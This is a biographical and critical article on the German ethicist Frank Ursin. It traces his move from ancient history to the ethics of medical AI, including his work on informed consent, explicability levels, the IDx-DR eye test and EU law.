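# Frank Ursin: from ancient history to the ethics of medical AI

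## From ancient history to a medical ethics institute (2005 to 2020)

Frank Ursin is a German medical ethicist at Hannover Medical School. He writes about what doctors must tell patients when artificial intelligence (AI) helps diagnose them, and how fully anyone must be able to explain what such a system does. His staff profile there, *PD Dr. phil. Frank Ursin*, lists AI ethics, data ethics and human-machine interaction as his main subjects. In October 2025 the school awarded him the habilitation, the German post-doctoral qualification to teach a subject independently, for a thesis on AI in diagnosis. Until 2020 he published almost entirely as a historian, first of Greece under the Roman emperors and then of medicine.

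### Training

Ursin studied Ancient History, Journalism and Philosophy at Leipzig University from October 2005 to March 2011 and earned a Magister Artium, an older German degree roughly equal to a master's. The CV in Hannover Medical School's *Academic career* then lists half a year as a research assistant in Leipzig and four years on doctoral scholarships. The state of Saxony-Anhalt funded the first three months, and the Gerda Henkel Foundation, which supports historical research, funded the rest (January 2012 to October 2015). In October 2014, before finishing his dissertation, he also began studying Protestant Theology at Leipzig, but he stopped in March 2016 because he was about to move to Ulm. Martin Luther University Halle-Wittenberg awarded him a doctorate in June 2016 for a thesis in ancient history. The degree is a Dr. phil., a doctorate in the humanities, and he has no medical degree.

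### Greeks under Roman rule

Ursin's dissertation became a 340-page book, *Freiheit, Herrschaft, Widerstand* (2019) ("Freedom, Rule, Resistance"). It examines why Greek authors in the first three centuries AD wrote so much about the Greek past, when Rome had ruled Greece for generations. Ursin argued that some Greeks used the past to make a fundamental criticism of Roman rule. He rejected both the view of many earlier scholars, who took this writing for escapism or an antiquarian taste, and that of more recent ones, who have described educated Greeks of the period as at ease with being both Greek and Roman.

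His central concept is *Defizienzerfahrung*, the experience of a lack. An author who dwells on the Greeks' defence of their freedom against Persia reminds his readers of something they no longer have, so the comparison works as a complaint even if he never mentions Rome. Ursin needed this concept because open complaint is largely missing from the surviving texts, which he attributed to the Roman victors' control over which books survived and the Greek losers' fear of punishment. He also argued that Greeks treated identity as a zero-sum game, so that a Greek who made a Roman career risked losing his standing as a Greek among other Greeks. Ursin called such people collaborators.

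Inger Kuin, a classicist at the University of Virginia, assessed the book chapter by chapter in *Against Hybridity* (2020), a ten-page review for the journal *Histos*, and accepted about half of it. Kuin found the method persuasive on Plutarch's *Precepts of Statecraft*, a work of advice for local politicians. Plutarch tells them which episodes of Greek history to mention to their citizens and which to avoid, so the politics of memory is explicit in the text and Ursin needs little interpretation to show it. Kuin also agreed that an interest in the past was more than escapism, because it had so many practical consequences for a city's fame or a man's position.

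This way of reading is harder to defend when a text appears to praise Rome. In a speech praising the city, Aelius Aristides congratulates the Romans on Greek cities that are free of conflict and rich in votive offerings and art. Ursin read this as meaning the opposite, a complaint about quarrelling cities and looted art. Kuin replied that a reader can reach this interpretation only by first assuming that Aristides felt oppressed. The objection is serious because a reader who treats both lament and praise as criticism could never conclude that an author was content.

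Kuin also doubted the supporting claims. Roman book-burning was sporadic, and some of Appian's books on the conquest of the Greek East did survive. "Collaborator" is an odd word for people whose cities had belonged to the empire for centuries. Ursin's strongest case was the politician Callicrates, whom the travel writer Pausanias portrays as a traitor. But Callicrates lived at the time of the conquest, about three hundred years before Pausanias's readers, and Pausanias uses words for flattery and friendship with Rome, never one for working together. Kuin concluded that Ursin often succeeds in showing that Greek criticism of Rome grew after Augustus, but that the supposed divide between collaborators and loyal Greeks "does not find strong footing". The online journal *sehepunkte* also reviewed the book in 2020.

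Ursin was still writing on the subject in 2024, when he reviewed a collection of essays on resistance under the Roman Empire for the journal *Plekos*. He wished that the contributors had examined the Greek and Roman terms for resistance before looking for hidden expressions of it, so he accepted their results only with a caveat. Kuin had made much the same point about the vocabulary of Pausanias.

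### Halle and Ulm

Ursin changed departments before he received his doctorate, joining the medical history and ethics institute at Halle in November 2015. Its director was Florian Steger. According to *Florian Steger*, a profile by the publisher Franz Steiner Verlag, he had studied medicine, classical philology and history, and had headed the institute since 2011. On 1 July 2016 Steger took the chair at Ulm University and became director of its Institute of the History, Philosophy and Ethics of Medicine. Ursin started work there the same month and stayed until September 2021. The change of direction appears in his publications in 2016, with a chapter on whether antiquity had diseases of affluence. Steger edited the volume, and the chapter's test case was gout in Lucian, a satirist who also figures in Ursin's dissertation.

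The rules for licensing doctors largely explain why a medical faculty would employ an ancient historian. The federal regulation of June 2002, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Approbationsordnung für Ärzte* (2002), requires universities to examine medical students in a set list of subjects and cross-disciplinary areas before the practical year that ends the degree. One of these areas is "History, Theory, Ethics of Medicine", which has been compulsory since the winter semester of 2003/04. Its three parts count as a single field, so a faculty has good reason to put them in one institute. For *History, Theory and Ethics of Medicine*, Schildmann, Bruns and colleagues (2017) sent a questionnaire to the 38 institutions responsible for this teaching, received 29 replies, and counted 19 faculties with at least one professorial chair in the field.

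People in these institutes have argued for years over how well history, theory and ethics fit together. According to Universität Würzburg's *Scheinvergabekriterien*, the current rules for passing the course, every lecture there combines the three, starting with a historical overview of the topic and moving on to its theory and ethics. Ulm has a similar breadth. In *Welcome to the Institute of the History, Philosophy and Ethics of Medicine*, Steger describes research from antiquity to modern times, work on ethical problems in medicine, and professional ethics consulting. A historian at such an institute works alongside ethicists and can change subject without changing employer, as Ursin did after about four years.

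### Gout, skin and a bewitched patient

Before that, Ursin wrote about the history of medicine. His own *Publications* (2026) lists ten peer-reviewed historical articles from 2018 to 2021, nine of them co-authored with Steger. Four of the ten deal with skin care and chemical peeling, three with one Renaissance treatise, and the others with gallstones, gout and a fifteenth-century town physician.

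The gout article is about colchicine, a drug from the autumn crocus that doctors still prescribe for gout. Historians had credited its first medical use to Alexander of Tralles, a physician of the sixth century AD. For *From poison to drug* (2019), Ursin and Steger searched the full text of Greek and Latin literature for Alexander's name for the plant and several possible synonyms, which produced 48 passages. They found two recipes by Jacobus Psychrestes, a Byzantine physician of the fifth century, two more in Aëtius of Amida, and one patient who died of an overdose. The earliest trace was in the second-century writer Lucian, who mentions a plant called *bolbos* as a gout remedy.

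The second-century date depends on an identification that could be disputed, because *bolbos* is an ordinary Greek word for a bulb and Lucian was not a physician. The case for Jacobus is stronger but less surprising. Alexander himself credited one of his recipes to Jacobus, and a separate article, *Severus Iatrosophista, Theodosius the Philosopher and Jacobus Psychrestos*, also names Jacobus among those who introduced the treatment.

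Ursin, Steger and Claudia Borelli had used the same kind of search a year earlier for *Katharsis of the skin* (2018). Chemical peeling is a modern term, so they first had to choose the closest Greek words. They chose *smexis* and *tripsis*, roughly wiping and rubbing, plus four words for the substances applied. The search found 27 agents, a number that depends on the words chosen. Ancient physicians recommended these agents for cleaning the skin, improving its looks and treating its diseases.

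That article opened with the story that Cleopatra bathed in donkey's milk. Ursin returned to it two years later in *The mother of chemical peeling* (2020), the only one of the ten articles he wrote without a co-author. No ancient source supports the story about Cleopatra. It was Poppaea Sabina, the second wife of the emperor Nero, who took the milk baths. Ursin traced the confusion to 1930s films, in which the actress Claudette Colbert played both women. The 1963 film with Elizabeth Taylor then made Cleopatra's bath famous, and dermatologists writing about the origins of their methods repeated the story as fact.

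Wolfgang Reichart (1486 to about 1547), town physician of Ulm, wrote the Renaissance treatise. Ursin, Rubeis and Steger, who discuss it in *Impotenz und Hexenglauben* (2020), found it in a collection of 589 of his texts, mostly letters, that survives as an early modern copy in Hamburg. It is undated, but they place it in the 1530s because it resembles a treatise he wrote in 1534. The patient reported that a woman had gripped him by the throat and that a shudder had run down to his genitals. Since then he had been unable to have an erection, though he could still ejaculate. Many physicians of the time would have blamed witchcraft and sent him to a priest.

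Reichart argued in four steps. First, the trouble began with a particular event, so the man had not been born with it, and because Aristotle treats all motion as a process with a cause, even a spell must act through natural causes. Second, Reichart took from Hippocratic medicine the idea that veins run from behind the ears to the genitals, so a malicious touch at the neck could do harm further down if God allowed it and the devil took part. Third, he held that an erection needs fluid from the brain for semen, air from the heart to fill the organ and heat from the liver for desire. The patient lacked neither semen nor desire, so something had to be blocking the air from the heart. Fourth, Reichart cited the Persian physician Avicenna for the rule that unused parts of the body waste away, which explained why the man's organs had shrunk. Reichart concluded that natural means could remove the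 blockage, since the demons had made it by natural means. He prescribed a spice mixture, an ointment, rest, music and a diet that included figs, egg yolk and the brains of birds.

Ursin and colleagues place the treatise in the transition from scholastic to more empirical medicine. They admit that its anatomy is wrong and that nobody took it up because it was never printed. In a companion article for urologists, *The Pathophysiology and Therapy of Erectile Dysfunction in a Newly Discovered Treatise* (2020), the same three authors go further and credit Reichart with rejecting supernatural treatment. This is too strong, because Reichart also advised praying to God, partly to strengthen the patient's soul, and could not promise a cure where demons might have been involved.

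Ursin's *Publikationen* (2020), a list of his work as of June that year, contains only historical work. His 2020 publication closest to his later interests is a letter to a psychiatric journal, in which he and Moritz Wigand used data mining to look for gaps in research on COVID-19 and mental health. His first peer-reviewed original articles on AI appeared in 2021.

### Consent, principles and the black box

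Those articles rely on two standard ideas from medical ethics and one from computing. One is informed consent, a patient's valid agreement to a procedure, which ethicists commonly divide into five elements. The doctor must disclose the relevant information, and the patient must understand it. The patient must also be competent, meaning able to weigh the options, and must agree voluntarily, without pressure or manipulation. Finally, the patient must make a decision. A signature does not make up for a missing element, and a doctor may disclose every risk without the patient understanding any of them.

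The American philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out four principles of biomedical ethics in a textbook first published in 1979: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (doing no harm) and justice. No principle generally ranks above the others. A doctor must follow each one unless another weighs more heavily in the case at hand. For example, beneficence and non-maleficence conflict when a test would catch a disease early in some people but also send many healthy people for a painful biopsy. Informed consent falls mainly under autonomy.

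The idea from computing is the black box, an AI system whose users cannot follow how it gets from input to output. One example is a neural network used to find tumours in X-rays. The computer represents each image as a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each point, and the network passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed rule and passes the result to the next layer. The final output is a score, such as 0.93 for "tumour present". The weights start out random, so the scores are worthless at first. Developers then run the network on thousands of X-rays for which doctors have already recorded the right answer, and after each batch a training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the scores can become accurate, even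 on new images.

Nobody writes a rule such as "look for a shadow with ragged edges". The network contains millions of weights, and a single weight does not usually correspond to anything a radiologist would recognise. An engineer could print out all of them and still not know why this X-ray scored 0.93. The score might depend on the tumour, or on a mark that one hospital's machine leaves in the corner of its pictures. A doctor who relies on the score can tell the patient what it was, and perhaps how often such scores are right, but not what in the image produced it.

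## First papers on medical AI in Ulm: what to tell patients, and whether explicability is a principle (2021)

Ursin's first articles on AI deal with a doctor who has a result and cannot say what produced it. Florian Steger and Cristian Timmermann co-wrote all of them. Timmermann, an ethicist, joined the Ulm institute in November 2020 after research posts in Israel, Mexico and Chile, and later moved to the University of Augsburg. His fields include theories of justice and applied philosophy in agriculture.

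The change of subject began shortly before he arrived. The literature search for Ursin, Timmermann and Steger (2021), *Explicability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, took place on 8 October 2020. The literature searches for two more articles were done by mid-January 2021, and all three appeared between March and July.

### Movement sensors for older patients

Ulm University also had an AI project at the time that aimed to recognise everyday movements, such as getting up from a chair, from sensors that older patients wear during rehabilitation. The university's *AKTISmart KI* dates the project to 2020 to 2022 and lists ethics, data security and product liability among the project's questions. The Federal Ministry of Health supported the work, as the university reported in *Federal Ministry of Health supports project about deep learning*. Two papers that Ursin co-wrote on the same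 subject probably belong to this project, since the dates fit and one co-author, Timo Ropinski, came from the Ulm computing group behind it.

The first paper, *Aligning Patient's Ideas of a Good Life with Medically Indicated Therapies* (Timmermann, Ursin and colleagues, 2021), describes a hypothetical sensor that detects the same movement of both hands at the same hour every week. The patient may be opening a bottle of wine. If he takes drugs that should not be taken with alcohol, his doctor must choose between respecting his privacy and preventing harm. The doctor cannot consult him without raising the matter he wanted to keep private.

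They proposed a conversation before therapy starts. It draws on the capability approach, a theory that judges how well people live by what they are able to do and be. The doctor asks about four areas of life: politics, work, social and cultural activities, and care. For each, the patient says whether it matters to him, whether he needs to take part in person, whether he knows of alternatives, and how important it is on a five-point scale. The authors admitted that most clinicians may have little time for this, and they had not tried it with patients.

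By the time of the second paper, *Conflicting Aims and Values in the Application of Smart Sensors* (Predel, Timmermann and colleagues, 2022), Timmermann was in Augsburg and Ursin in Hannover. Predel and colleagues reviewed 33 articles and found that sensors help patients live independently but reduce their privacy. Measuring at home can also make the data less accurate and lead to fewer meetings with medical staff. They recommended sensors that patients can switch off and that collect as little data as possible.

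Patients may worry less about privacy than ethicists do. Orzechowski, Skuban-Eiseler and colleagues interviewed 11 patients aged 73 to 90 for *User Perspectives of Geriatric German Patients on Smart Sensor Technology in Healthcare* (2023), a follow-up from Ulm that Ursin did not co-author. Nine had no concerns about privacy, and the other two worried only about outsiders such as health insurers. The interviewers presumed that the patients understood technology poorly, but they had not measured this. The patients may instead have weighed the risk and accepted it.

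### Predicting Alzheimer's disease before symptoms

In the first of the 2021 articles, *Ethical Implications of Alzheimer's Disease Prediction in Asymptomatic Individuals through Artificial Intelligence*, Ursin, Timmermann and Steger (2021) asked whether doctors should offer AI predictions of Alzheimer's disease to people who feel well. One model could already predict the disease from brain scans more than six years before the final diagnosis. Ursin and his colleagues screened 844 records, kept 18 publications and sorted the arguments in them for and against offering such predictions.

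People who know their risk can arrange their money, housing and care while they are still competent. But no treatment available in 2021 changed the course of the disease. A prediction could be wrong, and even a correct one could lead to depression, stigma or trouble with insurers and employers. The authors also cited evidence that in the first month after diagnosis, suicide is three times as common among dementia patients as among other people, though not in the long run.

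They concluded that doctors should test people without symptoms only on request and only within research, and that screening whole populations was ethically questionable. Respect for autonomy supports testing only on request, because it includes a right not to know. In a survey of German hospitals, 81% of physicians acknowledged this right, yet 75% said they always told patients the result. But they wrote that doctors should not use this right to hide the existence of such tests. Patients cannot request a test they have not heard of, so someone has to raise the subject, and the article leaves open who should do so.

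Only four of the 18 publications mention AI, deep learning or predictive modelling in their titles. Most of the arguments come from an older debate about biological markers and would apply equally to a blood test. According to the authors, AI adds opacity. Patients in interview studies had wanted to know how a measurement on a scale became "elevated" or "not elevated", and the authors thought AI could not provide this explanation because it only sorts people into those with and without the condition. This is overstated, because a network usually produces a score, though not a reason for it.

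The premise about treatment has since weakened. Drugs against amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of Alzheimer's patients, are now approved in the United States, which strengthens the case there for detecting the disease early, according to the review *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Imaging Dementia*. The review adds that the drugs' benefit in ordinary practice is unproven and that their side effects in the brain can, rarely, be fatal. The counselling standards that Ursin and colleagues called for are still not well developed, according to *Dementia risk estimation in persons at risk and the predictive turn*, a study protocol from 2025.

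### What to tell a patient about an automated eye test

In the Alzheimer's article, the authors called it an open question whether doctors must tell patients that AI is involved, although their conclusion already required it. They took a firmer position four months later in an article about an eye test.

Diabetes can damage the retina, and patients often notice nothing until they start to lose their sight. IDx-DR lets general practices screen for this damage, known as diabetic retinopathy, without an eye specialist. A worker with minimal training photographs the retina, and software on the manufacturer's servers analyses the picture. The result is either a referral to a specialist or a repeat screening in 12 months. In 2018, IDx-DR became the first device the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved to make a screening decision on its own.

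In *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Ursin, Timmermann and colleagues asked what patients should be told before they agree to this test. Under US law, a doctor may not have to mention the AI, except perhaps when the patient asks. They still considered it unethical not to tell patients, because silence may amount to deceit.

They searched two databases in January 2021. The first search, on consent and AI in diabetic retinopathy, produced 537 records. Only four articles described how researchers had obtained consent, and none specified what patients should be told. They then searched for informed consent and AI in general, which produced 60 records and 11 usable articles. From these they took eight items that arise from the AI itself and would not come up in an ordinary eye examination.

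| Element of consent | What the patient should learn | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | An algorithm is involved, without a physician's oversight | Respects the patient's values and preferences |
| Disclosure | The result may be a false alarm or miss the disease | A risk that comes with the technology |
| Disclosure | The system may be biased | The same |
| Disclosure | Attackers may break into it | The same |
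| Disclosure | Whether and how anyone will use the patient's data beyond the diagnosis | Data ownership, security and privacy |
| Understanding | What data go in and what comes out | Patients can know this much even about a black box |
| Understanding | How the system learned from examples | Patients have a right to know how a decision came about if no physician took a meaningful part in it |
| Voluntariness | The right to a second opinion from a trained physician | Consent includes a right to alternatives as well as a right to refuse |

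The other two elements of consent, competence and the decision itself, stay the same. The authors acknowledged a difficulty with the last item in the table. A second opinion here means a visit to an eye specialist, which the device is meant to spare most patients.

To explain the risk of a wrong result, Ursin and his co-authors suggested giving patients the test's accuracy. IDx-DR has a sensitivity of 87.2%, so it flags about 87 of every 100 people who have the disease at a stage that needs referral. Its specificity is 90.7%, so it correctly clears about 91 of every 100 people who do not. Patients cannot judge from these figures alone how far to trust their own result, and a patient who hears only "87% accurate" could easily misunderstand a positive one. If 100 of 1,000 people screened had the disease, the test would find 87 of them and miss 13, but it would also refer about 84 of the 900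 others, so nearly half of those referred would not have needed it.

Bias is harder to explain. Many developers train such systems on public collections of eye images that do not represent human diversity, so a system may do worse on groups that are rare in its training data. The authors thought IDx-DR was less prone to this bias because it had been trained on a diverse group of 819 people. However, the article they cite reports the trial that tested the device. A diverse trial is good evidence about accuracy, but it does not show what the training data contained.

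The checklist records what other writers had proposed, and some of it has little support. All three risks come from one article by Maximilian Kiener, and the item on data use comes from another article, about rheumatology. Nobody had checked whether patients want to be told the eight items or can understand them.

### The manufacturer's reply

Abramoff, Mortensen and Tava (2021) replied in November in a commentary with the same title, which welcomed the article but disputed several of its statements. Michael Abramoff, an ophthalmologist at the University of Iowa, is founder, executive chairman and shareholder of Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR. Chris Tava also owns shares in the company, and Zachary Mortensen declared no financial interest.

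They first objected to the phrase "AI-aided diagnosis". They wrote that IDx-DR is fully autonomous and that the company therefore accepts liability for its performance. The correction is fair, though Ursin and colleagues had described the device as diagnosing without a physician's oversight. It also weakens their statement that physicians remain responsible for the diagnosis, but not the checklist, because a patient has more reason to want to know about a machine that decides alone than about one that advises a doctor.

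The second objection was that IDx-DR is not a black box. According to Abramoff and colleagues, it relies on biomarkers, which are known signs of the disease, rather than on any patterns a network picks up. If so, it counts against Ursin and colleagues' claim that the more opaque an algorithm is, the more accurately it performs. But Ursin and colleagues had also written that a doctor using IDx-DR cannot show a patient the suspicious area, as a radiologist can with an X-ray. Abramoff and colleagues did not dispute this in their reply. They described a label, issued with each result, that covers the algorithms, their accuracy and the evidence for them. This is useful but does not explain why a particular patient needs a specialist.

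The two sides also differed over European law. Ursin and colleagues wrote that the EU's data protection regulation prohibits fully automated decisions, and later in the same article that it gives patients a right to human oversight when such decisions are made. Abramoff and colleagues answered that IDx-DR was certified in Europe for autonomous use and complied with the regulation. There was little dispute about consent. Abramoff and colleagues agreed that telling patients about the AI "should be considered", which is weaker than the duty Ursin and colleagues had in mind, and said that the company trains doctors and operators to discuss it. They did not challenge the items on second opinions, cyber-attacks or data use.

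Research on consent in this field has moved slowly since. In *A Narrative Review of Ethical Issues in the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Crew, Reidy and colleagues (2024) narrowed 1,878 papers on the ethics of AI in diabetic retinopathy to nine. One was the article from Ulm, and Abramoff had co-written two others. Seven were literature reviews, and none was a study of what patients understand. Crew and colleagues repeated the advice to describe the system's input and output, and added that patients should also be able to consent to the use of their data to develop such systems. They called for primary research, which the checklist still needs.

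### Is explicability a fifth principle?

A doctor can learn from a checklist what to say, but not what to do when the most accurate system is also the hardest to explain. Many people who write AI guidelines have wanted more than a checklist. In 2019 Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls condensed 49 principles from six sets of guidelines into five. Four were the familiar principles of biomedical ethics, and the fifth was explicability, which combines intelligibility ("How does it work?") and accountability ("Who is responsible for the way it works?"). Floridi and Cowls argued that explicability enables the other four principles, because without it nobody can tell whether a system meets them or hold anyone to account when it does not.

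Ursin, Timmermann and Steger tested this proposal on radiology, where medical AI was most advanced. They found seven white papers and statements by professional associations, published between 2018 and 2020. All seven called, at least implicitly, for something like explicability, and all gave the opacity of AI systems as a reason. The French radiologists made the strictest demand, that a doctor who cannot explain an algorithm's result to the patient must not use it, even as a second opinion. None of the seven mentioned the five-principle framework. Five named no ethical framework, and the European Society of Radiology adapted the three laws of robotics from a science-fiction story by Isaac Asimov.

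The authors argued that the associations' reasons all rest on principles that medicine already has. Radiologists want to understand a system so that they can catch its errors (non-maleficence) and check that it helps the patient (beneficence). Patients need an explanation to give informed consent, so respect for autonomy requires one. Autonomy also covers patients who cannot be treated and still want to understand their condition. Justice applies when a decision denies someone care, because that person is entitled to reasons, and when some patients get their questions answered and others do not.

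If the four principles already require explicability, a fifth adds no new duty. Each added principle also makes the others count for less and makes conflicts between them harder to follow. Beauchamp and Childress ground their principles in a morality they believe everyone shares, and a rule about software doesn't fit well there. The authors concluded that explicability is an additional safety protocol for AI. They still wanted to keep the word as a reminder to doctors that informing a patient takes more than handing over information.

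The conclusion that four principles are enough depends on the conceptual argument, because the seven documents show only what radiologists worry about. That argument is strong for intelligibility and weaker for accountability. The authors used "explicability" mainly for the duty to make information understandable, and they largely followed the associations in holding that the radiologist stays responsible. Digital Diagnostics' acceptance of liability shows that other arrangements are possible.

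Jonathan Adams, of the University of Oslo, answered them directly in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2023). He argued that critics of the fifth principle wrongly expect every principle to sit at the most general level of morality. In the earlier version of Beauchamp and Childress's theory, principles were "mid-level". They stood between grand moral theories and everyday rules, and they had authority because followers of different theories could accept them. Adams argued that explicability qualifies, since followers of any plausible theory will agree that professionals must understand their tools if they are to answer for the results. There is also a precedent in Joseph DeMarco's 2005 proposal of a "mutuality principle", which requires people to prevent conflicts between the other four. It is about those principles and does not follow from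 them.

Adams's main example is a model that predicts which pneumonia patients are likely to die. It learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, which was true only because the hospital had sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor who used the model to decide on admissions would send asthma patients home. Retraining can fix this flaw once someone has spotted it, but an opaque model may contain others that nobody has noticed.

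Critics could reply that doctors are black boxes too, since they often cannot say how they reached a judgement. Adams answered that a doctor's training and professional norms can explain a decision even when the doctor cannot, and that AI has no such background. This is only partly convincing, because professional norms explain why doctors in general send asthmatic patients to intensive care, but not always why one doctor had a bad feeling about a particular patient.

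A fifth principle is needed only if it would forbid something that the other four allow. The pneumonia model fails this test because non-maleficence already forbids sending people home to die. A harder case would be an opaque system that large trials have shown to be more accurate than doctors for every group of patients, used on someone who knows that nobody can explain its results and wants it anyway. The four principles seem to permit this. A fully independent principle of explicability would still count against it, but Adams's version gives little reason to object, because it is meant to help satisfy the other four and the trials have already done that. Adams could reply that trials may miss a hidden flaw, but that is a concern about harm, which non-maleficence already covers.

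Ursin, Timmermann and Steger therefore have the better argument on whether explicability adds a duty. Adams is right on the narrower point that serving other principles does not by itself disqualify explicability from being one. Beauchamp and Childress treat truthfulness and confidentiality as rules that follow from their principles, and explicability would fit well among those rules.

Some writers still call for the fifth principle without addressing this argument. Nasir, Siddiqui and Ahmed (2025), in *Ethical-legal implications of AI-powered healthcare in critical perspective*, wrote that the need for it "becomes clear" when one compares the four principles with others proposed for AI, and then gave Floridi and Cowls's definition. In a hospital the choice between four principles and five may change little, since doctors owe patients an explanation either way. Ursin, Timmermann and Steger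 held that doctors must not use opaque systems without "a certain degree of explicability", but left the required degree to further research.

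## The move to Hannover and the four levels of explicability (2021 to 2023)

When Ursin left Ulm, it was still an open question how much a doctor must explain to a patient. In October 2021 he became a research associate at Hannover Medical School, in the Institute for Ethics, History and Philosophy of Medicine. Sabine Salloch heads the institute. According to her staff profile, *Prof. Dr. med. Dr. phil. Sabine Salloch*, she studied medicine and philosophy at Marburg, holds a doctorate in each, and practised as a physician for two years before research posts in Bochum and Greifswald. Her group already had federal funding for a project, listed in the school's *Research projects*, on the ethics of software that supports clinical decisions.

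Ursin also kept working with researchers in Ulm. He, Salloch and Timmermann wrote *Levels of explicability for medical artificial intelligence* (2023) with two computer scientists there, Felix Lindner and Timo Ropinski. Ursin wrote the first draft. Salloch wrote the part on informed consent, Lindner the part on methods for explaining AI and Ropinski the part on using those methods in radiology, while Timmermann contributed to every section. Some earlier writers had demanded that doctors be able to follow how a medical AI system reasons, and others had put accuracy first. The five tried to mediate between these positions by asking what a patient needs to know to consent.

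### Four kinds of opacity

Ursin and his co-authors combined two earlier accounts of why AI is hard to understand. In 2016, Jenna Burrell had named three causes: companies keep secrets, most people cannot read code, and algorithms at full scale are too complex for even their programmers to understand. Two years later, Agata Ferretti and colleagues started from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and described four things that a person affected by an automated decision may not know. Ursin's team matched each of these four things with a level of explicability, their umbrella term for whatever makes an AI system less opaque.

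| Level | Question it answers | Opacity it reduces | Physician's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure | Was an AI system used? | The patient does not know that AI is involved | Not to deceive |
| 2. Intelligibility | How do AI systems generally work? | General epistemic opacity: not knowing how such systems learn and classify | To communicate the general risks of AI |
| 3. Interpretability | How does this specific system work? | Specific epistemic opacity: not knowing this system's training data, rules and limits | To identify its risks for this patient or group |
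| 4. Explainability | Why did the system reach this decision about this patient? | Explanatory opacity: not knowing what links the input to the output | To be prepared to challenge or defend the decision |

Doctors may fail to tell patients about AI because they don't realise that their image archive contains it, or because they expect patients to be afraid of it. The authors considered this silence deceptive if it lets a patient believe that only people worked on the diagnosis. The two older accounts fit together poorly here. For the first kind of opacity, the authors propose opening the code to auditors, which addresses Burrell's worry about company secrets but would not tell patients that AI had read their scans.

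Intelligibility covers the risks that AI systems share, such as biased training data and people's tendency to favour a machine's suggestion. Interpretability matters because products differ. The American College of Radiology listed 209 AI systems on the market, and a system that recognises only 15 diseases can't help a patient who has a different one. The authors wrote that, to contest a result, patients need to know what data went in, how developers trained and tested the system, how accurate it is, and who makes the final decision.

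At the fourth level, a doctor needs reasons to justify the next step or to disagree with a colleague, whereas a patient mostly wants to understand the illness. The authors therefore thought doctors should have access to the system's reasons. They also thought that explaining the technology to a patient beyond a certain amount of detail is more than duty requires, since it takes time from other patients.

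### Choosing a level

They gave doctors two rules. The first is to follow the patient's wishes. Patients have a right not to know, but they must claim it themselves, so the doctor discloses that AI is involved and asks how much more they want to hear. A patient who knows a lot about computers may skip the general introduction and ask about the particular system, while one who knows a lot about medicine may want only the reasons for the result.

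In the second example, a patient goes straight from the first level to the fourth. This conflicts with how Ursin and his co-authors presented the levels. They called them consecutive steps, and Ursin drew them as an iceberg to be read from the top down. It is better to treat the levels as options that patients can choose from, because a person can understand why a doctor suspects a tumour without knowing how machine learning works.

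Under the second rule, the doctor should offer more levels the more invasive and less reversible a treatment is, and the more it may reduce the patient's quality of life. In one of the authors' two cases, an AI system finds lung cancer on an X-ray, which points to surgery or chemotherapy, so they called for the highest level. They did not take either case through each level, but here the radiologist would first say that software had examined the image, and then that such software learns from X-rays people have labelled and can repeat their mistakes. Third, the radiologist would explain which diseases this product recognises, how often it misses a tumour or raises a false alarm, and whether its training data included people like this patient. Finally, the radiologist would show which part of the image led to the result.

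Doctors normally have a tissue sample examined before they start chemotherapy, so the AI result alone justifies only a biopsy, which is a much smaller step. The authors did not say whether to judge the stakes by the next step or by everything that may follow.

In the other case, software estimates a person's age from an X-ray. The authors thought disclosure was enough because the test is neither invasive nor irreversible. The higher levels would cover how software learns from X-rays of people whose age is known, how far off this product's estimates tend to be and for whom, and which features of the bones produced this estimate. A patient may have little use for any of that. But authorities in several European countries use X-rays to help decide whether a young asylum seeker is a minor, and an error of two years could deprive that person of the protection given to children. The asylum seeker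 would need at least the third level to contest the result. The criteria were designed for treatments and don't cover legal consequences unless one reads "quality of life" very broadly.

### From a checklist to a sliding scale

In 2021 Ursin's group listed eight things that patients should learn before an automated eye test. In the 2023 article, disclosure was the only fixed duty left, and the rest had become a matter of degree. This is partly because the eye test works without a physician, while the 2023 article deals mainly with systems that advise one. The risk of cyber-attack and the right to a second opinion, both on the 2021 list, have no clear place in the four levels.

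German law may give doctors less freedom to choose a level than the scale suggests. The Civil Code requires them to explain the nature, risks, prospects and alternatives of a procedure, unless the patient explicitly declines to be told. Ursin and colleagues inferred that doctors must explain the general risks of AI and say how suitable a specific system is for the diagnosis. These duties belong to the second and third levels, yet the authors concluded that only disclosure is required in every case. The relevant sections of the Code do not mention AI, so the inference that doctors have these duties is open to dispute. If it is right, a German doctor must normally go beyond disclosure even when the stakes are low.

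The group also became more cautious about European law. In the eye-test article, Ursin and colleagues had cited Article 13 of the GDPR as the basis for a patient's right to know how a diagnosis is made. In 2023 they wrote that the regulation contains no legally binding "right to explanation", because only a recital, an introductory passage, mentions one. People still have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Graziani and colleagues (2022) reported in *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* that lawyers disagreed about this phrase, with some reading it as a right to an explanation and others only as a right to be informed.

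In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice took the more demanding view, going further than the 2023 article. It ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a credit check, that a person can require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The ruling covers only automated decisions, so a doctor who weighs an AI result and reaches an independent diagnosis would probably fall outside it. A doctor who simply follows the result might be covered, because the court had held in an earlier credit case that a score can itself count as an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it.

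The EU's AI Act contains further duties for high-risk systems, which generally include AI in medical devices. Users must be able to interpret the output, and those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits. Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024), in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, took this to mean that developers must either build a model simple enough to follow or add an explanation method. The wording they quoted is looser, since it refers to users taking into account the interpretation tools "available". It also serves the doctor using the system more than the patient. These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

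### Explaining a result from an image

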